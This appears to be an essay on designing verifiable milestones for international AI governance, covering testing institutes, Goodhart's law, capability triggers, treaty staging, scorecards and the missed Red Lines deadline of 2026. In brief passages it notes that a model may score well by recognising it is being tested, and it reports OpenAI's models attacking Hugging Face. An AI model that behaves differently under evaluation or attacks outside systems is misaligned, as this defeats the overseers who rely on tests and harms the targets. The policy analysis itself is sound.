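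For the goal of technical expertise in government, a weak milestone is that a testing institute exists. A stronger one is that the institute tested every frontier model before release last year and could have delayed any of them. The weak milestone is easy to observe, and several governments have reached it, but an institute can exist for years without examining an important model. Britain would miss the stronger milestone because its institute can't stop a release. The power to delay a release is harder to check if the institute has never used it. Outsiders can look for the law that grants the power, or the institute can rehearse a delay with a willing developer.

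People often set milestones without saying who is accountable for missing them. Britain's Climate Change Act makes a government minister legally responsible for meeting the 2050 emissions target, so Parliament and the courts know whom to hold to account. When a milestone is assigned to "the international community", no particular person or body is responsible for meeting it.

The table gives illustrative milestones for five other goals, and a way to cheat on each of the stronger ones.

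| Goal | Weak milestone | Stronger milestone | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every large developer has published a safety framework | Auditors chosen by the regulator found that each developer kept its promises | Promise very little |
| Secure weights | Each developer has adopted a security standard | An outside team with a set budget spent six months trying to steal the weights and failed | Hire a weak team |
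| Accountable chips | A registry exists | Inspectors found 98% of a random sample of chips where the registry placed them | Leave the hardest chips to find out of the registry |
| Verification tools | Two governments fund research | In a joint trial, each side caught nearly all the training runs that the other hid | Hide only the easy ones |
| International channels | Two governments have announced a hotline | Both sides answered every surprise test call within ten minutes for a year | Staff the line with people who can't reach a leader |

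### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. A measure is informative at first because people who pursue the goal also happen to raise the measure. Once money or reputation depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not advance the goal.

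Suppose a testing institute has one team and 48 working weeks a year. A thorough test takes six weeks and a superficial one takes two days, so the team can do eight thorough tests or 120 superficial ones. If developers release 20 frontier models and the institute has promised to test them all, most of the tests will have to be superficial. The institute would reach its milestone but know less about the most dangerous models than if it had tested eight of them thoroughly.

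Developers can also exploit the definition, for example by calling a new model a minor update that needs no test. Even if everyone involved is honest, a model could score well partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

One remedy is to pair measures so that cutting corners to improve one tends to worsen the other. The institute could report both the share of models it tested and the number of serious dangers that others found in models it had passed. Superficial tests would let it test more models, but others would then find more dangers that it had missed. Testers can also vary their tests and keep the details secret, though the public then has to trust them more.

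### Dates and capability triggers

A milestone can be due on a calendar date or when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Dates suit budgets and legislation, but setting a date for a safeguard requires a forecast of when people will need it.

The length of software tasks that leading models can manage grew from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. If a government had decided in March 2024 to be ready by the end of 2027 to test agents that can handle 12-hour tasks, it would have been nearly two years late. If it had instead set the milestone to fall due when models reached that level, the deadline would have arrived when the tests were needed. If progress had stalled, the government would also have avoided an unnecessary expense.

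OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a trigger of this kind, and Astra set it off without anyone having to predict the month. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. How well a trigger works depends on the access and independence of whoever checks it, and outsiders may not know that a model kept inside a company has crossed the threshold.

A trigger also needs a response that people have agreed on beforehand. In September 2026, leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement doesn't specify the thresholds, and the response it describes is a meeting. If the length of tasks that models can handle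 kept doubling every three months and the meeting took six months to arrange, that length would have quadrupled by the time states met.

When progress is fast, capability triggers suit safeguards that people can switch on quickly, such as a pause in training or tighter security in a finished building, but they work badly for anything slow to build. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every three months, a three-year project that waits for a trigger would finish 12 doublings later, when models could handle tasks about 4,000 times as long. Slow projects need a start date set in advance, though the safeguards they produce can still come into force at a capability threshold.

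### Order and lead time

Some milestones depend on others. Suppose two governments want to be able to verify a limit on AI training. The durations here are assumptions, chosen to show the method:

- Training enough technical staff takes 24 months.
- Counting the chips takes 18 months and can happen at the same time.
- Testing the verification tools jointly takes 12 months and can't begin until the staff are trained and the chips counted.

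The joint test can't start until the slower of the two earlier tasks is finished, so the whole plan takes 24 + 12 = 36 months. The table shows what happens if one duration changes.

| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 36 months |
| Counting chips takes 6 months longer | 36 months |
| Counting chips takes 9 months longer | 39 months |
| Training staff takes 6 months longer | 42 months |
| Joint testing takes 6 months longer | 42 months |
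| Training staff takes 6 months less | 30 months |
| Training staff takes 12 months less | 30 months |

A delay in training or testing postpones the result by the same amount, while the chip count can run up to six months late without postponing it. A government that can afford only one improvement should therefore speed up training. Once training is six months shorter, shortening it further won't bring the result sooner unless the chip count speeds up too.

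The 36-month estimate is also slightly optimistic, because either of the parallel tasks can delay the test. Suppose training is equally likely to take 18 or 30 months, and the chip count 12 or 24. The averages are still 24 and 18 months, but the slower task takes 18, 24, 30 or 30 months in the four equally likely combinations. That is an average of 25.5 months, which raises the expected total to 37.5. The assumption about joint testing may also be optimistic, since Lucid's trial of verification devices on just 16 chips will take 18 months.

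If the governments started in January 2027, they would finish the tools at the end of 2029. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The tools would come one to two years too late if the earliest forecast is right, and at least three years early if the latest is. But a median forecast leaves a 50% chance that automation comes sooner, so someone whose median is early 2030 thinks it almost as likely as not that automation will arrive before the tools do.

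Overlapping the tasks could save more time than speeding them up. If the first trained staff were ready after 12 months and could start on the chips already counted, a joint test at fewer sites could finish at the end of 2028, leaving time to fix the problems it revealed.

### A standard, a staged treaty and scorecards

One proposed standard for AI governance is modeled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It draws on about 50 overviews of AI safety measures from governments, companies, academics and civil society, and groups the measures by purpose. The standard has three goals: create safe transformative AI, make sure deployed systems are safe, and make society resilient to disruption. These goals are divided into nine subgoals, such as giving regulators visibility into AI development and securing AI from bad actors. Arrows show where one part depends on another. The standard is meant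 to give governments a common benchmark, so that critics can point out where a law falls short and by what year it needs to improve.

The AI standard so far sets out goals and subgoals without milestones. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals, by comparison, have 169 targets, many with a deadline of 2030, and more than 230 indicators. Regulators' visibility could fairly easily become a milestone, for instance by measuring the share of large training runs that a regulator knew about before they began. "Increase government control of AI" is harder to turn into one, because people disagree about whether more control is better. The UN's experience also suggests that the method has limits, since indicators can make failure visible without preventing it. In 2024 the UN reported that only 17% of the targets it could assess were on track.

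Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has stages that build up to the full agreement. These let governments test their cooperation on small commitments before they accept large ones. But the researchers warn that AI advances would weaken the agreement, so if the stages take too long, the full treaty might no longer work by the time it takes effect.

The draft also suggests conditions for lifting its restrictions, which may include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions sensibly depend on knowledge rather than a date, but a consensus is hard to observe unless the treaty specifies whose agreement counts. Otherwise, a government could appoint only experts who already agree in order to lift the restrictions early, or appoint a single expert who will never agree in order to keep them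 in place.

Scorecards apply milestones to companies that have already made promises. Jackson's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* cites research that found AI companies keep voluntary safety promises only about 52% of the time. This is evidence against relying on promises alone, but an average gives every promise equal weight. A company that publishes five reports and skips five difficult security measures scores 50%, the same as one that takes the security measures and skips the reports. Scorecards that rely on public documents can also reward companies for publishing more, whatever they do in private. The Nunn–Lugar scorecard was better in this respect because it counted destroyed weapons.

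### The Red Lines deadline

The most prominent attempt to set a date for international action was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. By mid-2026 the call had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes.

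The campaign based its date partly on capability forecasts, citing experts whose median estimate for AI that could copy itself and spread across the internet was 2027. It also proposed interim steps. States could endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could define a clear and verifiable set in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. This last step is much weaker than the headline demand for an enforced agreement.

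By early December 2026 there was no such agreement. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Indian summit produced a New Delhi Declaration, but the campaign's account of its progress mentions no endorsement of red lines there. It mainly describes six workshops and talks with diplomats from over 20 countries. The same six dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up at every workshop. That is some evidence of common ground, though the campaign organised the workshops itself.

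UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the July Dialogue in Geneva, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation. Red lines are not on that list. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, found that access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

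Diplomatic activity on AI was much easier to find. Between 3,000 and 4,200 people attended in Geneva, depending on the source. In September, 128 of 194 national statements at the General Assembly mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the September leaders' call when it came out (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the Security Council that week, the White House science adviser said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

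The Paris declaration of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) came closer in one respect, because developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This resembles one of the campaign's example red lines, a ban on systems that people can't immediately switch off. But the declaration gives no date for the mechanisms and doesn't prohibit models that lack them. Its text lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, not the six countries and ten companies in early press reports.

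Negotiations on another of the campaign's examples, a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, ended on 21 November with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Extending a deadline is the easiest option when no government faces consequences for missing it.

The Red Lines campaign's deadline was extremely short, but governments agreed to ban landmines in about the same amount of time. Canada invited them to negotiate a treaty in October 1996, and 122 signed it 14 months later. The campaign cites that treaty as proof that smaller countries can succeed when the largest military powers refuse to join. The comparison is less encouraging for AI because a red-lines treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers, whereas a landmine ban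 protects people in every country that keeps it.

The call's strengths were that it set a deadline and asked for enforcement as well as signatures. But it addressed governments in general, so no particular government has to explain missing the deadline, and it left the red lines to be defined in later talks. Supporters can argue that an ambitious deadline gets leaders' attention even if they miss it, and the September statement does use similar language about verification and thresholds. But there is no evidence that the campaign led to that language, which could also be a response to OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face two months earlier.

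Guterres has since asked for a global framework within a year, but he is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). His successor would be accountable for that deadline. A smaller milestone would be easier to enforce. The Paris signatories agreed to create a public repository of their test results. They could name an office to run it and promise that, by the next UN Dialogue in May 2027, it will contain results for every frontier model the nine companies have released since signing.
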